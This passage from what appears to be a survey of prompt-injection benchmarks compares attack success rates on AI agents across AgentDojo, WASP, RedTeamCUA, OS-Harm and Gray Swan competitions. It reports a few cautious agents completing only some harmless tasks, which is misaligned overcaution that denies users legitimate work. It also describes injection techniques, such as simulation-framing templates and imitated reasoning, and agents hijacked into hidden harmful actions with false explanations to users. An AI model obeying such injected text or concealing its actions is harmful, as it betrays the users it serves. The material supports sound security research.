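The training nearly stopped attacks that add random tokens but had much less effect on TAP, which writes normal sentences. It also protected less against TAP in the calendar scenario, whose tool Google had kept out of the training data, than in the email scenario. Shi and colleagues say that without the new attacks they would have concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is. Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%. These figures are for the model without the other safeguards in Google's products.

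### Twelve defences and the claims made for them

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations published the broadest of these tests. They took 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, and used the attack they thought most likely to work against each one. They report success rates above 90% against most of the 12, but these results come from three different kinds of test.

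Two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, address jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden content out of a model. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. These results don't directly measure susceptibility to indirect injection.

Two more defenses, StruQ and Data Sentinel, address prompt injection in models that only process text, without tools. StruQ trains a model to keep to its task when the data contains other instructions, but Nasr and colleagues' attacker succeeded against it in every case they tried. Data Sentinel tests the data in a trial prompt that contains a secret key, and treats the data as hostile if the model fails to repeat the key. Its designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the same attacker bypassed it every time.

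The other eight defenses protect agents, and Nasr and colleagues tested them on 80 AgentDojo scenarios from the Slack, travel and workspace suites. One of them is Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injection. Its developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96% with an evolutionary search.

The remaining seven can work with any model. The next table compares AgentDojo's standard note with the evolutionary search, which could try up to 800 texts per scenario:

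| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: standard note | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: standard note | GPT-5 Mini: search | Ordinary tasks completed by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| User's request repeated after outside text | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
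| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

Protect AI's success rates leave out goals that the filter made impossible by deleting the data the attacker wanted. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, the outside text probably caused them.

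In the GPT-5 Mini columns, the standard note never worked even without a defence, so a worthless defence would also have scored a perfect 0%. *AutoDojo* found the same problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, where the note succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the note still worked fairly often without a defence. PIGuard and MELON stopped it completely, but both failed against most of the searches.

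PIGuard was the most resistant of the filters on Gemini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Many of the texts that got past the filters read like routine office notes and contained no open attempt to override the user. Nasr and colleagues argue that a filter could catch such texts only by also blocking much more harmless text.

The two kinds of rate in the table aren't strictly comparable. The standard note had one try per scenario, while the search had up to 800 and needed to succeed only once, so its result is a scenario-level rate. The search also received detailed feedback, including the filters' confidence scores. But the number of tries explains less of the difference than one might expect. In the scenarios it broke, the search typically needed 13 tries against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and 46 with PIGuard in place. For GPT-5 Mini, the typical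 number ranged from 38 to 110, depending on the defence.

GPT-5 Mini clearly resisted the search better than the other models did, and the search's success rate against it stayed below 90% with every defence. Nasr and colleagues believe several parallel searches per scenario would raise the success rates against GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not run them. Results from their competition suggest that the search missed some weaknesses. In the 29 scenarios that both the human participants and the search attempted, at least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%.

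### The defences that held

Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which the agent sets its plan before reading any outside text, such as AgentDojo's tool filter. An attacker can't add a step to a finished plan, so in most of their scenarios the attack would have been certain to fail. Their results therefore apply to defences that try to recognise or resist hostile text, not to those that restrict what the agent can do.

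*AutoDojo* (June 2026) tested both types with the same adaptive attacker. The attacker uses a language model to diagnose why earlier texts failed and write a new one, and repeats this six times. Its only feedback is how often each text succeeded. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attacker raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0.0% to 28.0%, and against another filter, DataFilter, from 12.6% to 33.4%. Against DRIFT, which restricts the agent's tool calls to ones that follow from the user's request, the rate rose only from 2.6% to 6.4%.

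CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from and limits how the agent may use it, was the most effective defence overall. It also reduced the agent's usefulness more than any other defence on four of the five models. DRIFT cut the share of ordinary tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. Two other defences of this type, Progent and ROPE, reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points.

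Filters did worst when the user let outside text determine the agent's actions, such as by asking it to do everything on an online to-do list. With PIGuard, attacks on such tasks succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified the whole task. An injected item on a to-do list looks like every other item, so a filter that searches for suspicious commands can easily miss it.

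### Feedback against the benchmarks' own wording

*IterInject* (May 2026) measured how much the loop adds on newer models. Chen and colleagues started with attack strategies that Dziemian and colleagues had extracted from their public competition. After each attempt, a program labeled the result as success, partial success, detected or ignored, and described what the agent did. A language model read the label, the description and the history of earlier attempts, then rewrote the attack.

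| Model | AgentDojo: own wording | AgentDojo: refined attacks | InjecAgent: own wording | InjecAgent: refined attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 11.6% | 17.5% | 0.0% | 33.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1% | 26.5% | 2.0% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.3% | 32.4% | 3.6% | 64.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32.9% | 47.8% | 3.2% | 90.3% |

The refined attacks did better in every row, but the gains on AgentDojo were modest. On AgentDojo's workspace suite, GLM-5.1's rate stayed at 2.1%. One possible reason is that a small, 8-billion-parameter model rewrote the AgentDojo attacks, while a different model rewrote those for InjecAgent. Chen and colleagues did not test how much the attacking model's ability matters.

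A test on Qwen3.5-27B with InjecAgent's direct harm goals separated the effect of the starting strategies from the effect of the loop. The plain instruction never succeeded. Revising it in the loop raised the success rate to 18.3%, using the competition strategies without revision raised it to 24.2%, and combining the two raised it to 66.7%. A low success rate for an adaptive attack may therefore only mean that the program started from poor strategies.

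AgentDojo's optional defences varied in how well they protected DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The refined attacks succeeded 18.8% of the time when markers surrounded the outside text, but only 0.4% of the time with the tool filter, the same rate as attacks using AgentDojo's own wording.

Chen and colleagues also attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running MiniMax-M2.1 instead of Claude. The refined attacks fully achieved five of nine goals, compared with one for the plain instruction. Neither fully achieved any of the three goals that involved lasting changes to files or the agent's memory. The set-up approved the agent's actions automatically, whereas a user who checked each request would have had more chances to stop an attack.

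### The case for keeping fixed suites

Fixed suites take less compute than adaptive attacks. Testing a fixed note once in each of Nasr and colleagues' 80 scenarios takes 80 runs of the agent, while searching for an attack in each scenario could take up to 64,000, and the researcher has to repeat this for every combination of model and defence. *AutoDojo*'s six rewrites per goal take far less compute than those searches, but still more than a single pass. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) used only 40 scenarios for its adaptive tests because running every attack on every scenario would have been too expensive. It chose scenarios in which the model was already vulnerable, so its adaptive attack success rates, which reached 50.0% against defences that had looked strong, don't describe AgentDojo as a whole.

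Fixed suites are also repeatable, because anyone can run the same text later and check the result, though the model's answers will vary somewhat. Nasr and colleagues report that their search varied a lot between runs, and *AutoDojo* argues that attacks developed with human help are neither reproducible nor scalable.

The strongest argument for fixed suites is that they put every model through the same test. Nasr and colleagues used different attacks and benchmarks for different defences, and they warn against using their figures to rank the defences. Even with the same number of tries, adaptive attackers differ widely in how often they succeed. *AutoDojo* tested five against undefended GPT-4o-mini. Its own attacker succeeded 52.4% of the time, and the best of the other four succeeded 23.1% of the time. If two companies publish adaptive rates of 52% and 23%, the difference could come entirely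 from the attackers they used.

The counterargument is that fixed suites compare models on the wrong thing, namely how well they resist particular texts, which developers may have used in training. The ranking may not hold when the attack changes, and the gaps between models may change too. The two Claude models, for example, looked almost equal until they faced stronger attacks. Researchers had already seen the same problem with image classifiers. *AutoDojo* notes that in 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen image defences whose designers had tested them with adaptive attacks, though evidently not strong enough ones.

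That history is also a reason for caution about adaptive tests. A low attack success rate in an adaptive test shows only that one attacker, with one budget, mostly failed. Nasr and colleagues likewise think that no experiment can prove a defence robust, and that the most researchers can do is try hard to break it and fail.

Fixed attacks are still useful for narrower purposes. They expose the weakest models and can quickly show that a new version is vulnerable again to an old attack. They also catch cases like Google's classifier, against which attacks developed elsewhere did better than adaptive ones.

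When comparing models, it makes more sense to fix the attacking program and its budget than the attack text. *AutoDojo* does this by publishing its program along with a library of attacks already optimised for particular models and defences, and some developers now test with a standard adaptive attacker such as Shade. The resulting attack success rates still depend on the model that writes the attacks, so researchers have to use the same one throughout a comparison and replace it as better ones appear. These tests also let the attacker see whether each attempt worked, which someone who emails a stranger's agent often can't.

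## 2025: tests move to browsers and desktops

The agents in InjecAgent and AgentDojo worked only with text and tool calls. With a computer-use agent, the harness sends the model a screenshot, sometimes with a text outline of the page, and the model returns a click at certain coordinates or text to type. The harness performs the action and sends a new screenshot.

An attack can fail in more ways when the agent works through a browser or desktop than when it calls simulated tools. The agent has to reach the page with the hidden instruction, have the right part of it in view, and treat the text as something it should act on. It then has to carry out the attacker's goal without pressing the wrong button or returning to the user's task, which may take many clicks where a simulated tool needed one call. Three benchmarks from the spring and early summer of 2025, WASP, RedTeamCUA and OS-Harm, tested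 agents under these conditions.

### WASP: agents that start the attack but don't finish it

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested web agents on working copies of the code-hosting service GitLab and a forum like Reddit, filled with pages from the real sites. Earlier tests had often let the attacker add pop-ups or rewrite the whole page. Evtimov and colleagues considered this unrealistic, since someone who controls a shop's checkout page can collect card numbers without hijacking anyone's agent. Their attacker is an ordinary user who can open a GitLab issue or write a forum post but can't change the layout or other people's comments. In the main results, the attacker also knows what the user has asked for.

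The attacker's 21 goals include deleting the user's project and changing the email address on the user's account. Evtimov and colleagues combined each goal with two simple user tasks, such as commenting on a post, and two forms of attack to make 84 tests. A model judge reads the agent's reasoning and actions and decides whether the attack diverted the agent from the user's task. A program then checks the site to see whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal.

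| Agent | Diverted | Attacker's goal achieved | User task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, tool-calling harness | 53.6% | 0.0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o, text outline | 32.1% | 1.2% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o, text outline and screenshot | 42.9% | 3.6% | 69.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, screenshot | 58.3% | 6.0% | 56.0% |
| o1, tool-calling harness | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |

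The attacks diverted o1 in 72 of the 84 tests, but it achieved the attacker's goal in only 14. To find out where attacks failed, the researchers labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand for one user task and all 21 goals. In nearly half of these runs, the model's first action after reading the injection served the attacker. It sometimes then returned to the user's task. Often it clicked on unrelated things, even when its reasoning showed it was still pursuing the attacker's goal.

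Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". The phrase fits the runs in which the agent got confused better than those in which it returned to its job, since returning may reflect some real resistance. But the agents were certainly weak. On ordinary tasks from an older benchmark that uses the same two sites, o1 completed 21%, GPT-4o at most 19% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2%. They did much better on WASP's user tasks only because the researchers had picked easy ones.

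The table also mixes differences between models with differences between harnesses. Attacks diverted GPT-4o mini in 34.5% of tests with a standard web-agent harness and 53.6% with the tool-calling one. One would expect the opposite, because the tool-calling harness delivers web pages as tool results, which OpenAI had trained the model to give the lowest priority.

### RedTeamCUA: from a forum comment to the user's files

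WASP's attacks stay inside the browser. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) connects a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can reset after each run, to copies of three web services: a forum, the file-sharing site ownCloud and the chat service Rocket.Chat. In a typical scenario, the user asks the agent to install software by following advice on the forum, where a comment mixes real installation steps with an instruction to delete system files.

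The attacker can write only where a site normally accepts text. There are 864 test cases, which combine nine user tasks with 24 attacker's goals, each worded two ways. Liao and colleagues ran every case three times and reported the share of cases in which the attack succeeded at least once. GPT-4o often failed to find the page with the injection, so the main test starts with that page already open. A program checks whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal, and a language model judges whether it tried.

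| Agent | Tried | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 41.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74.4% | 31.2% |
| Operator, user approves everything | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| Operator, user stops the attack when asked | 14.1% | 7.6% |

Operator, OpenAI's computer-use agent, asks the user to confirm critical actions and pauses when it detects a possible injection. The table has two rows for Operator, one with an inattentive user and one with an attentive user.

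GPT-4o's success rate is far above its 1–4% in WASP. The three runs per case, the open page and the attacker's goals all help explain the difference. Deleting a file can take a single command, while stealing one requires finding it, copying its contents and sending them somewhere. No agent stole a file on the forum or the file-sharing site. GPT-4o tried in 88% of the theft cases on the forum but never succeeded. On Rocket.Chat, which is made for sending things, it succeeded in 30%.

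### How a better agent gets a worse score

A complete attack depends on three steps, so its success rate is a product:

*full-attack rate = share of runs that reach the injection × share of those in which the agent follows it × share of those in which it finishes*

Suppose a company tests four successive agents, each in 100 runs. The numbers are invented:

| Agent | Reached the injection | Followed it | Finished the attack | Followed, as a share of reached |
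|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 50 | 30 | 6 | 60% |
| Version 2 | 80 | 48 | 24 | 60% |
| Version 3 | 100 | 60 | 54 | 60% |
| Version 4 | 100 | 20 | 18 | 20% |

The full-attack rate rises from 6% to 54% over the first three versions because the agent gets better at using a computer. All three versions are equally likely to try to follow an injection. Before version 4, the company trains the agent to resist injections, which cuts that likelihood by two thirds, but version 4's full-attack rate is still three times that of version 1. A buyer who saw only the full-attack rate would conclude that the company's security had got worse, although the right-hand column shows that it improved. The buyer would still need the full-attack rate to know how often an attack does damage.

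Something close to this happened with real models. Liao and colleagues later ran several agents on 50 of their cases from the beginning, so that each agent had to find the page itself. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this halved the success rate on those cases from 100% to 50%. They then sorted the runs by hand according to how they ended, and their counts allow the same breakdown:

| Agent | Reached the injection | Followed it, of those | Finished, of those | Full-attack rate |
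|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, user approves everything | 39 of 50 | 23 (59%) | 21 (91%) | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35 of 50 | 32 (91%) | 25 (78%) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 39 of 50 | 30 (77%) | 24 (80%) | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 of 46 | 39 (89%) | 38 (97%) | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 of 50 | 25 (50%) | 25 (100%) | 50% |

Claude Opus 4.5 was about as likely to follow an injection as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its full-attack rate was 33 percentage points higher because it nearly always found the page and completed the attacks it started. Claude Opus 4.6 had the same full-attack rate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet for a different reason, which is that it reached every injection but recognised half as attacks.

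These rates are too high to represent the whole benchmark, because Liao and colleagues chose the 50 cases that had worked best against the agents in their main test. The table leaves out Claude Sonnet 4.5 because ten of its runs ended abruptly and don't fit any of the steps. Its full-attack rate was 60%.

Even the middle step can mislead, since an agent may ignore an injection only because it missed it. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports attack success rates of 30.9% for OSS-120B, an open model, and 66.2% for GPT-5.2. It attributes the lower rate to OSS-120B missing the injected content because of its limited context.

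An agent's limited ability can also inflate its attack success rate. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, found that GPT-4o completed none of the multi-step web tasks because it kept clicking on the same spot. One attack in six still succeeded, because that attack only aimed to make the agent stop working.

A cautious agent that avoids work altogether poses a similar problem. *SEAM* (2026) tested harms that an agent could foresee from what was on screen, with no attacker involved, and paired each harmful task with a harmless version. Five proprietary set-ups did the harmful thing at most 3.6% of the time, but three of them completed only 24–66% of the harmless versions. Nearly all the other models completed more than 90%.

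This doesn't mean that more capable models are generally easier to hijack. In their public competition, Dziemian and colleagues found a weak negative correlation between attack success rates and scores on a test of scientific reasoning (*r* = −0.31), but it wasn't statistically significant. Their scenarios showed the model the injection directly and gave it a single turn, so a weak agent had much less chance to lose track of the task. Under those conditions, attack success seemed to depend more on who developed the model than on its general ability.

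### OS-Harm and where a judge should look

OS-Harm, which Kuntz and colleagues released in 2025, also runs agents in a virtual machine, but besides injection it covers users who ask for something harmful and agents that do harm unprompted. Its browser can reach live websites, and it uses a language model to judge the record of what the agent did. Liao and colleagues criticise the access to live websites as a risk to outsiders and, like Debenedetti and colleagues, object to using a language model as the judge.

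Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, measured what such a judge misses, using 150 OS-Harm runs that people had already labelled as harmful or harmless. A judge that read only the agent's record caught 67% of the harms across all three categories, and a judge that inspected only the computer afterwards caught 64%. Counting a harm if either judge reported it raised the share caught to 77%. However, the judge that inspected the computer raised more false alarms, wrongly flagging 14 of 86 harmless runs, compared with 6 for the judge that read the record.

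Eight harms showed up only in the record. In three of them, the agent obeyed an injection without changing anything on the computer. A program that checks only the final state would count these runs as safe, as WASP's program does when an agent starts on the attacker's goal and gets stuck.

The human labels were also based on the record, which favours the judge that reads it. Setia and colleagues independently confirmed the harms in two other environments, where 53% of them were detectable from the record alone and the two judges together detected 94%. Measuring partial and complete hijacking therefore requires both kinds of evidence.

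### What stayed artificial

Cloned sites and resettable machines let an agent take harmful actions without hurting anyone, and attackers who can only post comments are much more realistic than attackers who control the whole page. But WASP and RedTeamCUA both arrange for the user's task to lead to the injection. WASP's harness directs the agent to the page that contains it. RedTeamCUA's attacker doesn't see the user's request and has to guess what people will want from a given page, but the benchmark includes only cases in which the guess is right. Liao and colleagues chose these high-risk conditions deliberately. The resulting rates therefore measure how often an attack works when the user's task leads to the injection, but not how often users have such tasks.

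Both benchmarks use crude attacks, built from fixed templates that heavily stress the importance of the injected instructions. This style had stopped working on newer models in InjecAgent. The user's files are invented, and RedTeamCUA's desktop always runs Ubuntu Linux.

Both also restrict the attacker to text, so they don't test misleading images or pop-ups. This omission may matter less than it seems. Saban repeated part of VPI-Bench, whose attacks appear on screen, with models from 2026. The models attempted the attacker's task in 1 of 30 runs with pop-ups and in 5 of 20 runs where the malicious text was part of the page's content.

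### Re-tests on models from 2026

The 2025 rates are out of date, and researchers can no longer repeat some of the measurements. Saban planned to include Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a direct comparison with WASP, but Anthropic had withdrawn the model.

The Qwen Team and XLANG Lab (2026), in *Qwen-CUA*, ran RedTeamCUA on four models, two of them Alibaba's own:

| Model | User tasks completed | Attacks succeeded | User tasks completed, Rocket.Chat only | Attacks succeeded, Rocket.Chat only |
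|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7% | 0.7% | 48.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 15.6% | 31.2% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-CUA | 74.0% | 16.4% | 32.6% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.7 | 70.5% | 36.6% | 28.8% | 24.7% |

In 2025 attacks had worked best on Rocket.Chat, but in this test they worked worst there for every model. The models also failed most of the user's tasks on that site, so their low attack success rates may again be partly due to incompetence, as *Qwen-CUA* warns. On ownCloud, GPT-5.5 completed every user task, and 37.2% of attacks succeeded. Claude Opus 4.8's low rate is more convincing evidence of resistance, because the model completed 97.9% of user tasks on ownCloud and only 0.7% of attacks succeeded.

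That result comes from the benchmark's fixed attack wording. In *SIR*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 50 random forum cases from RedTeamCUA and compared the fixed attack with an automated attacker that had up to ten attempts per case. They tested the attacker both with and without learning from its failures, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent also completed the user's task.

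| Agent | Fixed attack | Up to ten tailored attempts | The same, learning from failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 34% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 28% |

With the strongest attacker, the agents still completed 94–98% of the user's tasks, so incompetence can't explain much of the results. Claude Opus 4.6's 16% is well below the 50% Liao and colleagues found for the same model, probably in large part because they picked their most successful cases, while Xiong and colleagues drew theirs at random.

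Saban's experiment is the closest thing to a re-test of WASP. Saban wrote attacks by hand from the descriptions in several papers, including WASP, and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. No attack succeeded in 40 runs. In 28 of those runs, the agent could do the task when it wasn't under attack. Saban reports the rate for these runs separately, which partly addresses the capability problem. Across all the multi-step tests of these two models, attacks succeeded in 0 of 140 runs, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.6%. This count excludes a banking task whose correct answer changed during the experiment and on which Saban had recorded two successes.

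Saban then added a simple automated attacker with five tries per case, and it failed in all 100 runs. The same two models were far more vulnerable as coding agents. When Saban hid instructions in the skill files that such agents load for guidance, the most effective handwritten attacks succeeded in 100% of runs against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 79% against GPT-5.4.

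## Public attack competitions, 2025 to March 2026

Automated attackers such as Saban's can miss weaknesses that people find, as happened in Nasr and colleagues' competition. In public competitions, many people attack the same models.

Gray Swan, a company that tests models for AI developers, runs competitions on a public website called the Arena, where anyone can attack simulated agents for prize money. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such contests to test how well models resist attackers who adapt.

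### The Agent Red Teaming competition

The Agent Red Teaming (ART) competition ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Participants could attack an agent directly as its user or indirectly through data it would read, such as a log entry. An AI judge evaluated each attack, and participants could appeal to experts at the UK and US government AI institutes.

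Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, report these average success rates:

| What the attack aimed for | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Taking a forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Adopting a goal that conflicts with the rules | 7.0% | – |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

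Indirect attacks succeeded nearly five times as often as direct ones. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two kinds of attack didn't cover the same set of goals, but the difference is large in every category that includes both.

These rates are hard to compare with those from other tests because Zou and colleagues divide successes by user sessions, and one session can presumably contain many attempts. The 62,000 successes are 3.4% of the 1.8 million attempts, but the overall rate for direct and indirect attacks together is 12.7%.

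Every model failed at least once on every behaviour that participants tried to elicit from it. Some attacks worked on other behaviours and models with almost no changes. One template, with only the harmful request changed, succeeded on 58% of the behaviours with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% with Llama 3.3 70B. Zou and colleagues turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark that developers used to test later models. It has since been retired.

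### How the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena worked

Gray Swan's next large contest on the subject left out direct attacks. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, whose results Dziemian and colleagues published in March 2026, 464 people competed over three weeks for US$40,000. They attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios on three surfaces:

| Surface | Scenarios | What the agent worked with | Where the attacker could write |
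|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 18 | Simulated services for shopping, health care, finance and the home | A field such as a message or a product review |
| Coding | 15 | Copies of real open-source projects | A comment, a settings file or the description of a proposed change |
| Computer use | 8 | Simple web pages for bookings, approvals and content moderation | A sidebar, an advertisement or a similar spot |

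Each scenario began partway through a task, after the user had made a request and the agent had started work. The participant saw the conversation so far, which ended with a piece of outside data with one gap. The participant filled the gap, and the agent then had one turn to respond, in which it could call several tools.

Participants knew the exact tool call they had to provoke, including details a real attacker would have to find out first, such as the identifier of the email to tamper with. They could also see which tools the agent had already used, but not the tools' full descriptions.

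The single-turn limit helps attackers because the agent has little chance to lose track of the attack and the user can't ask a follow-up question that might expose it. But it also rules out attacks that build up over several exchanges.

The attacker's goals resembled the user's task. In earlier tests, the goal was often to make an agent send money while it was summarising a document. Here, attackers had to make an agent checking for urgent emails mark a message about a contract deadline as read, and make a coding agent add a security hole while fixing a bug. Such actions are harder to recognise as separate from the task, although the user would clearly not want them. Dziemian and colleagues did not vary how closely the goal matched the task, so we can't tell from the competition how much this helped the attackers.

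### The concealment condition

The competition required most attacks to leave no sign of the harmful action in the agent's final answer, because most people read that answer and not the log of tool calls. If an agent forwards a contract and mentions it, the user at least has a chance to react.

In one scenario, a user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. The attack is in another customer's review. It succeeds if the assistant posts a one-star review and tells the user it posted five stars.

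The program that checked the action compared the agent's tool calls, commands or clicks with the target. The model that judged the final answer scored it from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and the attack needed a high score on all of them. Concealment was always one of the criteria. An agent that carried out the action but sounded unsure about it would score 4 to 6, and the attack would fail. Another common criterion was whether the agent gave the user a false but convincing reason for its action.

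This model judge received the conversation with the attacker's text removed, which reduced much of the risk that an attack could mislead it. Participants could still influence the judge indirectly, because they often dictated what the agent should tell the user, and the judge received those messages.

Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both the program and the model as judges. Two used only the model, and seven used only the program, so a success in those seven doesn't show that the agent hid anything. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, a summary for Gray Swan's website, Dziemian (2026) overlooks these exceptions and describes concealment as a condition of every success.

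The condition makes a large difference to the rates, and the difference isn't the same for every model:

| Model | Carried out the harmful action | Of those, final answer also passed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 16% | about 53% | 8.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 3.1% | 41.9% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 2.7% | 37.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 2.1% | 23.7% | 0.5% |

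For the Claude models, the first column is the last column divided by the middle one. These values are estimates because the published rates are rounded and a few scenarios used one judge.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was 17 times as vulnerable as Claude Opus 4.5 when measured by successful attacks, but about eight times as vulnerable when measured by harmful actions. The three Claude models are also closer together when measured by harmful actions, because much of Opus's advantage over Haiku came from how often its answer revealed the attack. Revealing the attack is useful if the agent has marked an email as read, but it comes too late if the agent has sent a password to a stranger.

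The pattern doesn't hold for other developers. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite resisted attacks better overall than Nova 1 Premier, but when it did carry out the harmful action, its answer hid the injection more often (37.8% against 33.2%). Dziemian and colleagues conclude that obeying an injection and hiding it are at least partly separate tendencies, which means that a test of one can't replace a test of the other.

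### What the successes are divided by

Participants submitted about a quarter of their attempts for judging, so the overall success rate was 12.8% of submissions but 3.2% of attempts. If participants had become more selective about what they submitted, the success rate per submission would have risen without any change in the models.

Dividing by attempts has the smaller flaw of counting as failures any successful attacks that nobody submitted, so the 3.2% may be slightly too low.

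Dziemian and colleagues also removed exact duplicates, so if someone sent the same text to the same model in the same scenario ten times, that counts as one attempt. A copy with one word changed counts as a new attempt.

Whether success is counted by attempt or by scenario matters much more. About 60 of roughly 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded (0.5%), and these successes were spread across 13 of the 37 scenarios in the two main rounds (35%). Dziemian and colleagues excluded the other four scenarios from these rates because they belonged to a trial round. At least one attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios, and against DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario it could take part in.

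Both figures for Opus are correct, but either would mislead on its own. The 0.5% is an average over many people's attack ideas, bad and good. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, a single attack succeeded against the same model 4.7% of the time. The 35% is the result of sustained effort by many people, with about 320 attempts per scenario.

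The two figures together also show that Opus's weaknesses were concentrated. If every attempt had the same independent 0.5% chance of success and participants had spread their efforts evenly, 320 attempts on each scenario would have had a 1 − 0.995^320, or about 80%, chance of breaking it. Around 30 of the 37 scenarios would have been broken instead of 13. Uneven effort could explain part of this gap, but it seems likely that some scenarios were much harder to break than the 0.5% rate suggests and others much easier.

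Dziemian argues that even 0.5% is a serious risk because a deployed agent may read thousands of outside texts a day. This is true only if many of those texts contain attacks. The 0.5% is the success rate of deliberate attacks by people who could see the whole conversation, so multiplying it by the number of texts an agent reads would greatly exaggerate the danger.

### No plateau, but many copies

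Successful attacks on each model accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout. Dziemian takes this to mean that more effort always produced more successes.

That is right as a count of successes, but it doesn't show that participants kept finding new weaknesses, because someone with a working attack can change a few words and use it again. For Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, successes rose sharply at about the time that participants discovered templates that worked in many scenarios. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes similar evidence from an experiment with automated attacks. Training a model on the larger of two collections of these attacks usually left it easier to hijack, possibly because that collection mostly repeated a few tricks.

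Dziemian and colleagues searched the successful attacks for groups of near-identical texts. One participant wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group, and each presented the situation to the agent as a simulation with its own controls. With minor changes, this template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three of the other four groups also came from one participant each.

They also used language models to sort all the attempts into 27 broad strategies, assigning about four to each attempt. Text that imitated the model's own reasoning succeeded most often, at 4.3%, and emotional appeals least often, at 1.6%. Most of the others fell between 3% and 4%. Success rates varied much more between models, so the model a participant attacked mattered more than the broad strategy they chose. The best strategies differed between surfaces, though, and only one was in the top three for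 all of tool calls, coding and computer use.

### Differences between models and surfaces

Claude and GPT models had clearly lower attack success rates than the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, and Kimi K2 was in between at 4.8%.

As in ART, models' general ability was only weakly linked to their resistance to attacks, but this result comes from only 13 models, too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The weak link is clearer in individual comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. GPT-4.5 was far larger and more capable than GPT-4o but did not resist attacks correspondingly better in ART.

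Within a family, the more capable model often did better, as with the three Claude models and the two Nova models. Even within the Claude family, the comparison is imperfect because Haiku ran with thinking enabled, meaning it reasoned in writing before answering, while Sonnet and Opus ran without it.

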